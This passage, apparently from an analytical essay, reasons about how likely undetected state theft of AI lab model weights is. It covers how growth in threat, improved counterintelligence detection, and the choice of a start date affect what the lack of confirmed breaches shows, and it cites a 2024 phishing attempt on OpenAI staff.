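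Growth also makes averages misleading. In the rising case, the average is 0.375 breaches a year, even with every hidden breach counted. That is less than half the current rate, and less than a quarter of the rate in 2027 if the doubling continued. The range of 0.2 to 2 breaches a year for the six labs comes from decades of theft in industries whose value to foreign states changed more slowly, so it may be too high for 2023 and too low for 2026.

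Better detection has the opposite effect, making the recent absence of confirmed breaches a little more informative than the formula implies. A lab with dozens of counterintelligence staff should notice more than a lab where nobody had thought about spies, so a breach in 2026 is probably easier to discover than one in 2023 was. However, the new staff have had little time to find anything.

A late start date can also be misused. Someone who in 2024 started the window at ChatGPT's release, and in 2026 moves the start to Mythos because no theft has come out, can do the same with every new model, so that the absence of known thefts never counts as evidence. The start date should depend on evidence about what states want, and anyone who picks a recent one should accept that later years will count. If states began to want restricted models in the spring of 2026, then eight months without a known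 theft mean very little, but four or five such years with competent security teams watching would be real evidence that states were not getting the weights.

The known attempts can't show how large the threat is either. The phishing of OpenAI's staff shows that someone was interested in 2024, but nobody can tell from a failed attempt whether others succeeded. If the attributions are right, however, at least one state has tried, so a lack of attempts can't explain why the labs have no confirmed state breaches.
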